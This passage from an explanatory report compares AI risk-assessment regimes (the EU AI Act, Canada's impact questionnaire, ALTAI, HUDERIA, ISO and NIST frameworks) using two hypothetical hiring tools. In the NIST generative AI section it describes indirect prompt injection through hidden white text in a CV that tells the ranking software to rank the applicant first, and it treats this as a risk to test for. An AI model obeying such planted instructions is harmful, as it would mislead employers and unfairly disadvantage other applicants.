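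Weighing benefits is harder for hiring tools because the benefits and harms fall on different people. Tool A's accuracy mainly helps the employer and applicants with conventional careers, and it disadvantages women who took time off. Ebers also argues that risk analysis usually adds up effects across society, which can hide serious harm to individuals. A fundamental right, in his account, protects each person, and an act either violates it or does not. If that is correct, better measurement and a list of benefits would still not settle whether Tool A's treatment of women is acceptable.

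### Assessing a scenario instead of a purpose

*AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) offers an alternative to classifying systems by purpose. It adapts a method from climate change research, in which the harm a flood does depends on how severe it is, who lives in its path and what defences they have. An assessor describes a realistic scenario in which someone uses the system, and the same system can belong to different classes in different scenarios.

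The assessor begins with four determinants of risk, each of which has more specific causes that the authors call drivers. For Tool A, they might look like this:

- **Hazard** is the source of possible harm. Tool A learned from CVs that included few career breaks, its ranking can change with the layout, and it gives no reasons.
- **Exposure** covers the people, goods and values within reach of the hazard. Here these include applicants' equal treatment, their privacy and their chance of earning a living.
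- **Vulnerability** is what makes some of them more likely to suffer harm. A woman returning from parental leave is vulnerable to this tool, and so is an applicant who trained abroad.
- **Response** means the safeguards already in place, such as discrimination law, a complaints procedure, or recruiters who read a sample of the low-ranked applications.

The next step is to examine how the drivers interact, because adding them up separately can miss the worst cases. Some accumulate, while others compound each other, as they may for a woman who trained abroad and took a career break. A driver can also set off a chain of others. For example, because Tool A gives no reasons, recruiters may not notice that it undervalues returning mothers. Few of these women are then hired, and if the provider trains the next version on the employer's past hires, that version will have even fewer examples of them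 to learn from.

The method would assign Tool B a lower risk in the same scenario. The exposed values and the vulnerable applicants are the same, but the hazard is smaller. The responses work better because an applicant who learns that a career break counted against her has something specific to challenge. The method also distinguishes between employers who use the same tool in different ways, because each creates a different scenario.

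The assessor should also consider risks from outside the system, such as unclear liability law, and risks that regulation creates. For instance, if strict rules drove both tools off the market, recruiters, who have their own biases, would go back to skimming CVs.

Finally, the assessor tests whether a class is proportionate, using an approach from the legal theorist Robert Alexy. The burdens of the class must promote some protected value, and no less intrusive class may do the job equally well. The remaining question is whether the gain justifies the burden, for which Novelli and colleagues use this formula:

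weight = (I × Wx) / (C × Wy)

I is how severely the class interferes with the system's purpose, and C is how important it is to protect the value at risk in this scenario. Wx and Wy are the general importance of the purpose and the value. The authors score interference as 1 for minimal risk, 2 for limited risk, 4 for high risk and 16 for a ban, and use the same four numbers for light, moderate, severe and major importance. They suggest that a class is disproportionate if the result is below 1, because it protects too little, or above 4, because it burdens the system too much.

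For a hiring tool, the purpose could be efficient recruitment and the value at risk could be equal treatment. If both have the same general importance, Wx and Wy cancel out and the weight is I divided by C.

| Importance of protecting equal treatment | Minimal risk | Limited risk | High risk | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Severe | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
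| Major | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 1 |

If an assessor judges the stakes to be "moderate" for Tool B, the limited-risk and high-risk classes both pass the test. If the assessor judges the stakes to be "severe" for Tool A, the high-risk class and a ban both pass. If the assessor chooses "major" instead, only a ban passes. A one-step difference in judgement could therefore take Tool A off the market, and the assessor can't use the formula to decide which rating is right.

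Novelli and colleagues do not treat the numbers as exact. They accept that nobody can assign fixed values to fundamental rights in advance. Their sample calculations also use an 8, which is not on their scale. The method is more useful for making an assessor explain the scores than for producing them. Estimating how likely each harm is remains a separate problem.

They propose three uses for the method, based on drafts of the Act. The most ambitious, which they consider the least practicable, is for national authorities to assign classes by scenario. Another was to let deployers show that a system on the high-risk list posed no significant risk. The final Act leaves little room for this, and none for Tools A and B, because they profile people. The most promising use is in the risk management process that follows a high-risk classification. They assign that process to deployers, but Article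 9 imposes it on providers. Tool A's provider could use the method to decide which applicants to test for and which safeguards to add, but the tool's class would stay the same.

### When an updated system is still the same system

Tool A's provider updates it often, so someone has to decide when the tool has changed too much for an old assessment to still apply.

The Act addresses changes to a system already on the market or in use through the concept of "substantial modification", defined in Article 3(23). A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under Recital 128, the modified system is legally a new system and needs a new assessment.

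For Tool A, the rule might work as follows once the high-risk duties apply:

- The provider retrains the tool every month in a way that the original assessment described and covered. It remains the same system, even if some applicants move up or down the ranking.
- The provider replaces the underlying language model without having planned to, and the tool no longer meets its documented level of accuracy. It becomes a new system.
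- The provider makes an unplanned correction to the colours on the recruiters' screen. Nothing relevant to compliance changes, so it is the same system.
- The provider starts selling the tool for deciding which employees to promote. The intended purpose has changed, and it is a new system unless the original assessment covered that use.

The difficult cases fall between the second and third examples. The definition covers changes that affect compliance, but the recital covers changes that "may" affect it, which could include many more updates. A provider who wants to avoid the cost of a new assessment has an incentive to prefer the narrower reading.

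*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the example of a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease among older people, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new form of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that the system is the same. Many clinicians think it is a different system and want a full reassessment, partly because the new explanations are useless in conversations with families.

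Ferrario proposes identifying a system by its technical function, its trustworthiness profile and its trustworthiness level. The profile consists of the requirements the system must meet for a given use, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability, and documents that state how and to what extent it will meet them. The level summarises how well the system meets them at a given time. An updated system is the same one only if all three are unchanged. In the hospital case, the new fairness constraints and explanations changed the profile, so the updated system was a different one unless the provider had built such changes into the original commitments.

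Taken literally, this would make almost every update a new system, because some measurement always changes slightly. Ferrario therefore divides the possible results into a few plateaus, such as high, medium and low. Changes within a plateau do not count, but crossing a boundary is a reason to consider a new assessment. The boundaries stay the same from version to version. This would help with Tool A, because twenty small updates could each look harmless compared with the previous version but together take the tool from high to medium.

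Ferrario combines the properties into one summary, arguing that tracking each separately would set off too many alarms and that a temporary decline in one may be tolerable if the others remain high. The weakness of this summary is that Tool A could become worse for women and more accurate overall without leaving its plateau. A provider could prevent this by setting a minimum for fairness that no gain elsewhere can offset, but Ferrario leaves the weights and boundaries to the designer, who must declare and justify them. An improvement can also cross a boundary, so a provider who made the tool much fairer might have to pay for a new assessment. Ferrario presents the scheme as a conceptual aid for auditors and has not tested it on real products.

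The same criteria can also be used to compare two systems at a single point in time. Ferrario argues that the Act has no test for this when a system is not part of a regulated product. Suppose another company sells Tool A under a different name with a new user interface. If an authority finds that Tool A discriminates, it needs to know whether the finding also applies to the renamed version. Under Ferrario's test, the finding applies if the function, profile and level all match. Tools A and B share a function and a legal class, but their levels of fairness and accuracy differ, so test results for one are not evidence about the other.

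### In defence of the list

A risk class can also start a process, though most of these objections treat it only as a result. Once the high-risk duties apply, a provider of a hiring tool will have to manage risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, enable human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups. If both providers reported results for women and men, the employer would learn from the instructions how each tool performs for each group, which the class does not show.

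A list is a good way to trigger such duties because it is predictable and cheap to apply. A provider can tell before paying for any tests that software for ranking applicants will be high-risk, and an authority can usually check this from the sales material. Novelli and colleagues concede that broad categories are easier to approve and monitor, and that assessing risk by scenario could deter investment in the short run and lead to different results in different countries.

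If a system's class depended on measured risk, someone would also have to measure that risk first. That would usually be the provider, who would save money by finding the risk low. Tool A's class might change with every update. If a list sets the class instead, the provider has to do the testing whatever the results.

This defence also answers part of Ebers's complaint about evidence. Lawmakers had little data on harm from AI partly because hardly anyone had to collect it, and the logs and monitoring required for high-risk systems should produce some. The Commission can use that data to amend the list, but most of it will come from systems already listed. An unlisted harmful use creates no such records, so its omission may go unchallenged for years. Providers of harmless systems on the list still bear costs that bring little benefit.

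The defence is a weaker answer to Laux and colleagues. The detailed requirements use words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable", and the provider of a hiring tool is the first to decide what they mean. Tools A and B could both meet the requirements and still produce very different results for women. A list also doesn't help anyone decide whether last spring's test report is still accurate for Tool A. Until the duties apply, an employer choosing between the two tools has to ask the providers for the results.

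## Scoring a system with an impact questionnaire

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider determines a system's risk class mainly by comparing the system's intended purpose with a list. Canada's federal government instead has officials answer a questionnaire about a project. An online tool adds up points for their answers, and the total determines which safeguards the project needs. This numerical result looks more like a measurement than a legal class does.

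Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete the questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when they use software to make decisions affecting people's rights, privileges or interests, or to help officials make them. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 federal departments and applies to AI that screens résumés to choose candidates for interview. It does not apply to private employers.

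The directive also covers systems that do not use AI. A handwritten points table for ranking applicants is outside the AI Act but could need an assessment in Canada because it replaces or assists human judgement.

### How the score works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated on 28 May 2026, sets out the scoring rules. It has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps a department takes to reduce the risk. The examples in this table follow the wording in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

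| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Public scrutiny; service to disadvantaged groups |
| System | 9 | 17 | Who developed it; whether there is a manual alternative |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Trade secrecy; difficulty of explaining it |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Whether it concerns jobs, health, benefits and so on |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | How serious, lasting and reversible the effects are |
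| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information; whether the data represent the people served |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Which groups the department has consulted |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | Data quality checks; audit trails; ways to appeal; privacy |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** | |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Add the points from the six risk areas to get the raw impact score.
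2. Add the points from the two mitigation areas to get the mitigation score.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of its maximum, subtract 15 per cent of the raw score. Otherwise, leave the raw score as it is. The result is the current score.
4. Divide the current score by 169 and find the level for that percentage.

Since 80 per cent of 77 is 61.6, a project needs 62 mitigation points to get the deduction. It gets the same deduction for 62 points as for 77, and no deduction for 61.

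The level determines the duties, and each level generally adds to the duties of the one before. The duties below come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood before an amendment in June 2025.

| Level | Score | Official meaning | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little to no impact | Publish a general explanation of the system's role in decisions |
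| II | 26–50% | Moderate impact | Have at least one expert review the system; give notice that it is in use; analyse its effects on different groups; explain individual refusals |
| III | 51–75% | High impact | Have a human make the final decision; train staff; get approval from the department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high impact | Have at least two experts review the system; repeat the training; get approval from the Treasury Board |

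The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the 2025 amendment as strengthening transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials. An earlier draft, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed extending notice and staff training to Level I and requiring an assistant deputy minister to approve systems at the two lower levels.

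### A tool that drops a level

Suppose a federal department wants to use Tool A to rank job applicants. Its officials complete the questionnaire and get 98 risk points, which is 58 per cent of the 169 available, so the project is at Level III. They also have 61 mitigation points, one fewer than they need for the deduction.

The department then sets up another procedure that earns it one mitigation point. The deduction now applies and reduces the current score from 98 to 83.3 points, or 49.3 per cent, so the project drops to Level II. According to the table, a human no longer has to make the final decision and the deputy head no longer has to approve the system.

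Nobody has learned anything new about Tool A's behaviour. It still ranks qualified women with career breaks too low, and its ranking can still change with the layout of a CV. The new procedure may be useful. If it lets applicants appeal, for example, some may get a mistake corrected. But the department gets the point for having the procedure, before anyone knows how many mistakes it corrects.

The deduction can lower a project by at most one level. A project drops from Level III to Level II only if its raw score is between 51 and about 59 per cent, and from Level IV to Level III only if its raw score is between 76 and about 88 per cent. A project with a higher raw score stays at Level IV however good its mitigation is.

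The safeguards that a level requires don't lower the level by themselves, because a department must complete a new assessment to change it. Officials fill out the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, so measures they adopt in between can affect the final result.

### What the answers show about Tools A and B

Some of the questions do concern how a system behaves. The answers for the two hiring tools might look like this:

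| Question | Tool A | Tool B | Information the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the algorithm difficult to interpret or explain? | Yes | No | Whether Tool B's reasons are accurate |
| Will it continue to learn as people use it? | No, if only the provider changes it | No | How often the provider releases a new version |
| Has the department assessed performance for people of different genders, ages, races and so on? | Yes, after a test | Yes, after a test | How large the differences are |
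| Is the system at heightened risk of exploitation by malicious actors? | Unknown | Unknown | Whether instructions hidden in a CV work |
| Can the effects of the decision be reversed? | Difficult to reverse | Difficult to reverse | How often each tool makes a mistake |

In follow-ups to the question about groups, officials must say whether they found differences in performance and whether those differences are justified, and they can add details in a text box. A careful department would therefore report that Tool A passes over qualified women. But a reader would learn this from the description, because a yes or no answer cannot distinguish a gap of 2 percentage points from one of 20.

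Unknown answers can also make a system look less risky than it is. The Secretariat tells officials to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for safeguards it can't confirm. On the risk questions, however, a department that has never investigated hidden instructions can get a lower score than one that has looked and found a weakness. A few questions, including those on bias in the training data, offer "unsure" as an answer, which at least lets readers see that information is missing.

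Updates are also a weak point. Departments must review their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change. But the Secretariat does not normally count retraining a model as a significant modification if the retraining has little effect on how the system works, so Tool A could change many times between reviews without its published score changing.

### A published assessment of a hiring tool

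The Secretariat has used the questionnaire to assess Knockri, a commercial product that conducts structured interviews and scores the answers automatically. It planned to pilot the software in its own hiring and released the assessment on 28 February 2024, according to the Open Government Portal. The pilot covered applicants for administrative and executive jobs. Interviewing 400 candidates in person would have taken more than 400 hours.

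The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the pilot gives a raw impact score of 33, a mitigation score of 37 and a current score of 28. This put the project at Level I, which at the time required no peer review, notice or staff training. The EU lists software that evaluates job candidates as a high-risk use.

The low level is partly understandable given how the department planned to use the tool. Candidates could choose an in-person interview instead, staff could listen to the recordings, and the department intended to review all candidates regardless of their scores. It also planned to train hiring managers, although Level I did not require it.

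There was less evidence about the tool itself. The statement that it measured candidates equally well across demographic groups relied on research by the company that sells it. The department planned to compare the automated scores with human ratings and to look for differences between groups, "where technically feasible". Those tests could have shown how far to trust the tool, but the department published the level before it had any results.

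The result may also have depended on a single mitigation point. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* set the maximum scores at 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation. If these maximums applied to the Knockri assessment, the raw score was 26.2 per cent, which is in Level II. The mitigation score was 80.4 per cent, just enough for the deduction, which lowered the final score to 22.2 per cent, in Level I. With 36 mitigation points instead of 37, the project would have stayed in Level II, and the department would have had to get an expert review and analyse the effects on different groups.

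The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps officials manage claims reports a raw score of 30 and 29 mitigation points, too few for a deduction. Its current score was therefore 30, higher than the hiring tool's 28, even though the hiring tool had a higher raw score. Both tools were at Level I.

### Adding up different kinds of risk

The total combines points for different things. A project can get up to 55 points for its data, slightly more than the 52 available for its impact. A project that got all 52 impact points and no others would score 31 per cent of the available points, which corresponds to Level II. A project with no points for impact or for the type of decision could in principle get 109 points elsewhere, or about 64 per cent, which is enough for Level III, officially defined as "high impact".

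Real projects are unlikely to be so extreme, since decisions with serious effects usually involve personal data and attract public scrutiny. But moderate projects with different risks can still get the same total. Ten extra points for complicated data raise a project's score as much as ten extra points for lasting harm to applicants, although the two projects need different safeguards.

The mitigation score has a similar problem. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 points, so a department could consult nobody and still qualify for the deduction by earning at least 62 of the other 67.

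The score also depends on who answers. Officials rate several effects, such as those on people's rights and economic interests, on a four-step scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". Suppose each step is worth one point. If one team gives a project 84 points and another rates three effects one step higher, for a total of 87, the scores are 49.7 and 51.5 per cent. The first team's score puts the project at Level II and the second's puts it at Level III. The Knockri assessment contains only one team's score, so it does not show whether a second team would have agreed.

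### Advantages of an early, public assessment

A questionnaire is useful at the start of a project, when there is little to test and a department can still choose another tool or decide not to automate. The questions include whether the department has considered alternatives without automation and what would happen if it did not use the system. The department can answer them without paying for a trial on thousands of applications. Other organisations may reuse the questionnaire under an open licence.

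A more important advantage is that departments must publish the final results, including their written answers. This lets outsiders find out that the fairness evidence for Knockri came from its vendor. The results of a private employer's internal checks are usually much harder to obtain.

The directive also requires work that the score does not measure. At every level, departments must have processes to test the data and the model for unintended bias before launch and to monitor the results afterwards. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that projects at Levels II to IV need peer review. An expert reviewing Tool A could find the problem with career breaks even if the officials who completed the questionnaire had missed it.

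It is less clear what counts as a good enough result. A speaker who worked on the directive told Canadian parliamentarians that people had looked for the standard they needed to meet, but "that wasn't developed" (openparliament.ca). A department could know it had to test Tool A for bias without knowing how large a gap between men and women was acceptable.

The questionnaire also keeps changing. *AI Governance on the Ground*, an August 2024 review by the World Privacy Forum, reports that the officials in charge call the questionnaire a work in progress. An earlier edition had 85 questions, while the current one has 106 and different maximum scores, so raw scores from the two aren't directly comparable. Converting them to percentages adjusts for the different maximums, but the percentages still reflect different sets of questions.

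### ALTAI, a checklist without a score

*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) is a voluntary self-assessment for organisations that develop, buy or use AI. It turns the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI into questions. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote both the requirements and the list, revised an earlier version after a pilot that included fifty in-depth interviews with companies.

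Most of the questions are about what an organisation has done. They often begin "Did you put in place" or "Did you consider", and a team can answer them yes or no. Under fairness, for example, the team must say whether it tested for specific target groups, considered other definitions of fairness and consulted affected communities about the right one. Under accuracy, it must say whether it monitors and documents the system's accuracy and tells users what level to expect.

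The provider of Tool A could truthfully answer yes to all of these questions. It may have tested the tool on women with career breaks, found that the tool ranked them too low, and sold it anyway. The provider of Tool B could give the same answers about a tool that treats women and men almost equally. To tell the tools apart, the employer would have to ask for the test results behind the answers.

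ALTAI has no points or pass mark, which avoids the problem of adding up different kinds of harm. Organisations may leave out questions or add their own, so two completed lists may not contain the same questions. The expert group recommends completing the list with a team that includes developers, lawyers and the staff who will use the system. The group states that it does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements.

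Some questions are specific enough to expose a gap. A team must say whether it has had testers attack the system, and whether it has considered "model evasion", in which an attacker gets a system to classify data as the attacker wants. Instructions hidden in a CV are arguably an example, and neither hiring tool's provider could say that it had tested for them. But Finch and Butt (2025), in *Gaps in AI-Compliant Complementary Governance Frameworks' Suitability (for Low-Capacity Actors)*, cite a finding that ALTAI overlooks 69 per cent of known AI security vulnerabilities. They also consider ALTAI too weak on traceability and enforcement to serve as a basis for legal compliance without additions.

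### HUDERIA, an assessment centred on rights

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has developed a method that gives more attention to the people a system affects. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) guides public bodies and companies in assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is not legally binding, and users may reorder its elements or use only some of them.

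The method has four elements:

1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The assessors describe what the system is for, how its developers built it and how an organisation will use it. They identify who could suffer harm, and decide whether the system needs a fuller assessment or should not go ahead at all.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The assessors identify affected groups, consider how their own backgrounds might limit what they notice, and choose how to involve people.
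3. **Risk and impact assessment.** They work out how each harm could happen, then judge how severe and how likely it is.
4. **Mitigation plan.** They decide how to prevent or reduce the harms, in what order, and how people can obtain a remedy. They repeat the assessment as the system or its surroundings change.

For a hiring tool, the first element includes asking whether AI is a suitable solution to the employer's problem. If the employer gets too many applications because its job advertisements are vague, rewriting the advertisements might help more than either tool.

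In the second element, the employer could talk to women returning from parental leave and to people who trained abroad. Both groups might describe their experience in ways the recruiters had not thought to test. The Council of Europe lets the assessors decide whether to consult anyone, so an employer in a hurry could skip the conversations most likely to reveal a problem.

Severity has three parts in HUDERIA. Scale is the seriousness of the harm, scope covers how many people it affects and for how long, and reversibility is how far someone can restore them to their previous position. An assessor also judges the probability of each harm. For a qualified woman whom Tool A ranks too low, the answers might be as follows:

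- **Scale:** She loses the chance of an interview, which is more serious if she is unemployed.
- **Scope:** The harm could affect every woman with a career break who applies, and it grows if the employer uses the tool for years.
- **Reversibility:** The employer could reconsider her application, but only if someone notices the mistake before it fills the job.
- **Probability:** This depends on how often the tool ranks such women too low.

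Scale and reversibility would be similar for a woman whom Tool B ranked too low. The tools differ most in probability, which the assessor needs test results to estimate. HUDERIA shows which evidence is missing but does not produce it.

The Council of Europe does not prescribe a way to combine the four judgements. Assessors may use a formula, a matrix or a written argument. It advises them to consider both serious harm to a few people and minor harm to many. This approach makes it easier to avoid a total that hides severe harm to a small group, but two assessors who agree on every judgement can still reach different overall risk levels.

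Much of the supporting material is also unfinished. The 2026 edition has detailed lists of risk factors and rights for the context analysis, but the Council of Europe planned to develop the materials on stakeholder engagement later that year.

### Article 27 and ISO/IEC 42005

The AI Act requires its own impact assessment under Article 27. Finch and Butt explain that the requirement applies to certain deployers, including public authorities and organisations that provide public services, when they use high-risk systems for purposes listed in Annex III. A city government that used Tool A to rank job applicants would have to assess how it affects their fundamental rights, while a private manufacturer using the same tool for its own vacancies generally would not. The assessment covers more rights than a data protection impact assessment does, including non-discrimination and access to justice.

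Article 27 requires the deployer to describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long, whom the system is likely to affect, and what specific harm it could do them. The deployer must also set out its arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if harm occurs. The assessment therefore depends on the city government's own recruitment process, which a provider does not consider when determining the tool's risk class. But the article sets no maximum error rate or scoring formula, and Finch and Butt found that there was no harmonised method for these assessments.

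ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, is voluntary guidance that any organisation can use, including the private manufacturer. It covers when to carry out an impact assessment, whom to involve and how to document the effects on individuals, groups and society. The manufacturer could use it to plan an assessment of Tool A and to decide when an update requires a new one.

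## Running a risk management process under NIST and ISO frameworks

Organisations usually carry out an impact assessment at fixed points in a project, but they repeat the risk management process for as long as a system is in use. The best-known frameworks for this process come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and NIST. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a process of this kind.

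### The common cycle

ISO 31000 is an international standard for managing risks of any kind, from fires to currency losses. Its current edition dates from 2018. It contains guidance, not requirements, so auditors do not certify organisations against it. For an employer considering Tool A, the steps might look like this:

1. **Set the scope and criteria.** The employer decides that the process covers the ranking of applicants, and how much risk it will accept. For example, it might require a tool to find at least 80 per cent of the strong candidates.
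2. **Identify the risks.** Recruiters, lawyers and past applicants list what could go wrong. One entry is that the tool ranks qualified people with career breaks too low.
3. **Analyse them.** For each risk, the employer works out the cause, the likelihood, the severity and the effect of existing safeguards.
4. **Evaluate them.** It compares the results with its criteria and decides which risks need action.
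5. **Treat them.** It can drop the tool, have recruiters read every application with a career break, share the risk through insurance, or knowingly accept it.
6. **Monitor and review.** It checks whether the treatment works, and goes back to an earlier step when the tool, the applicants or the law changes.

The employer also consults the people concerned and keeps records throughout.

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and in practice these are usually the organisation's own. An employer could therefore record the career-break problem as the risk of a discrimination lawsuit, and rate it low because rejected applicants rarely find out why. The employer has to make fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives for the process to cover harm to them.

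ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts the cycle to AI by adding guidance under the same steps. One annex lists objectives that an organisation might overlook, such as fairness and transparency. Another lists sources of risk, including poor training data and a high level of automation, and a third links the steps to the stages of a system's life. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, a catalogue entry for a related standard, describes ISO/IEC 23894 as a source of methods for identifying and reducing AI risks. In step 2, the employer could use the annexes' lists to find risks it had not thought of, but it would still have to choose its own criteria in step 1.

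### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

NIST's framework covers much of the same ground with four functions. Govern applies to the whole organisation, while Map, Measure and Manage mostly concern particular systems. NIST divides the functions into 72 outcomes, such as having an inventory of AI systems. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, describes the approach as "outcome-based rather than prescriptive", which means that each organisation decides how to reach the outcomes. NIST does not prescribe a set of documents either, but an employer that worked through the functions would probably produce something like this:

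| Function | Main question | Document | Example entry for the hiring tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Who is responsible, and under what rules? | AI policy and inventory | The head of recruitment can switch the tool off |
| Map | What is the tool for, and whom could it harm? | Description of the use and its risks | People returning from parental leave may rank too low |
| Measure | How well does it work, and what is unknown? | Test report | Results for people with and without career breaks |
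| Manage | Should we use it, and how do we handle the remaining risk? | Decision record and monitoring plan | Repeat the test after every update |

NIST expects an organisation to know enough after Map to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. The employer might decide that it doesn't need a ranking tool for senior vacancies that attract only ten applicants.

Most of the evidence about the tools would come from Measure. Suppose the employer gives both tools 1,000 old applications, including 200 that experienced recruiters consider strong. A tool "finds" a strong candidate if it ranks the application high enough for an interview.

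| Strong candidates | Found by Tool A | Found by Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 with career breaks | 22 (55%) | 31 (78%) |
| 160 without career breaks | 148 (93%) | 125 (78%) |
| All 200 | 170 (85%) | 156 (78%) |

NIST also expects organisations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. The employer's report should therefore mention that nobody has tested what happens when an applicant hides instructions in a CV. The outcomes under Measure also include regular assessments involving independent assessors or people who did not build the system.

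Under Manage, the employer compares these results with its criterion of 80 per cent. Tool A passes and Tool B fails, even though Tool A misses 18 of the 40 strong candidates with career breaks and Tool B misses 9. If the employer also required at least 70 per cent in each group, neither tool would pass. If it required 75 per cent overall and 70 per cent in each group, only Tool B would pass. NIST leaves risk tolerance to the organisation, so the employer could follow the framework carefully and reach any of these outcomes.

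### The generative AI profile and the draft successor

On 26 July 2024 NIST published a profile that applies the framework to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. According to Dhiman, the profile covers twelve risk areas and suggests more than 200 actions, which NIST links to the four functions. The risk areas include false statements presented confidently, loss of privacy, harmful bias, and help with chemical or biological weapons.

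The profile is relevant to a hiring tool built on a language model. Its section on information security discusses indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read. For example, an applicant could hide a line of white text in a CV telling the software to rank them first. An employer using the profile would therefore have a specific reason to run the test that both providers have left out. The profile also covers components from other companies. If Tool A's provider buys its language model from a supplier, the supplier can change the tool's behaviour without the employer knowing.

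The SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the draft successor to the whole framework, has a new name but the same four functions, at least in the diagram NIST published with its announcement. Researchers normally use "super intelligence" (SI) for a machine far more capable than any human, but US agencies now use the term much more broadly. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last revised in September 2026, covers the agency's general work on testing, guidelines and standards. The OCC (2026), a US bank regulator, uses "SI" for software that banks use in credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service. The new name therefore probably does not exclude hiring tools. Version 1.0 remains the finished edition.

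### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

NIST's framework has no certificate, so an employer has to rely on a provider's own claim that it follows the four functions. A provider that wants outside confirmation can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, which was published in December 2023 and is the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system.

The standard follows the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle. The provider first sets a policy, assesses its risks and chooses controls, which are measures for dealing with those risks. It then puts the controls into practice, checks them through monitoring and internal audits, and corrects what does not work. ISO's standards for quality and information security use the same cycle, so a company that already follows them can extend its existing routines to AI.

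An annex lists 38 controls in nine areas:

| Area | Controls | Example for the provider of Tool A |
|---|---|---|
| AI policies | 3 | Write an AI policy and review it |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Give staff a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Record the data, software and skills the tool depends on |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess the tool's effects on applicants |
| System life cycle | 9 | Test the tool before release and monitor it afterwards |
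| Data | 5 | Record where the training CVs came from |
| Information for others | 4 | Tell employers about incidents |
| Use of AI | 3 | Keep AI systems to their intended uses |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Agree who is responsible for what |

The provider compares its own controls with the list of 38 and can leave some out if it justifies each omission in a document called a statement of applicability.

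ISO writes the standard but doesn't certify anyone. Separate companies called certification bodies carry out the audits, and national accreditation bodies check that these companies are competent. According to Dhiman, a certificate is typically valid for three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

Auditors read documents, interview staff and look at samples of records. For example, an auditor might pick one release of Tool A and ask for the test report. Suppose the auditor reads that the tool found 22 of 40 strong candidates with career breaks, and that a manager accepted this result under the provider's own criteria. The auditor can conclude that the provider tests its releases and that the right person approved this one. The auditor does not rerun the test, and the standard sets no minimum score.

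A certificate also has a scope, which may be limited to certain offices or products. A provider certified only for its payroll software could still mention the certificate in a brochure for Tool A, so an employer should ask for the scope and the statement of applicability as well as the certificate.

### Article 9 and the conformity assessment

Under Article 9 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. It must identify and estimate known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and update the assessment with what it learns from monitoring the system after sale. It must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. Tool A's provider would have to consider that recruiters might automatically reject the bottom half of the ranking, even if its manual prohibits this.

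The Act requires the provider to first eliminate or reduce the risks through design, as far as this is technically feasible. The provider must then add safeguards for any it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. If retraining Tool A on more varied CVs would fix the problem with career breaks, a warning in the manual would not be enough.

The provider must also test the system before selling it, using metrics and thresholds that it has defined in advance. This prevents it from lowering a threshold after seeing the results, but the Act does not specify what the threshold should be. Tool A's provider could decide beforehand that finding 50 per cent of strong candidates with career breaks was enough, and the tool would pass if it found 55 per cent. An authority could object that the threshold was not appropriate for the tool's purpose, but it would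 have no official figure to cite.

Before the system goes on sale, it needs a conformity assessment. Who carries it out depends on the type of system:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring tools and most other uses listed in Annex III | The provider |
| Listed biometric systems | The provider or an outside body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise an outside body |
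| AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I | Whoever the product law specifies, often an outside body |

For a hiring tool, the provider checks its own quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design and monitoring of the tool match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the tool. An authority responding to a complaint may be the first outsider to examine the results.

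### The state of the harmonised standards

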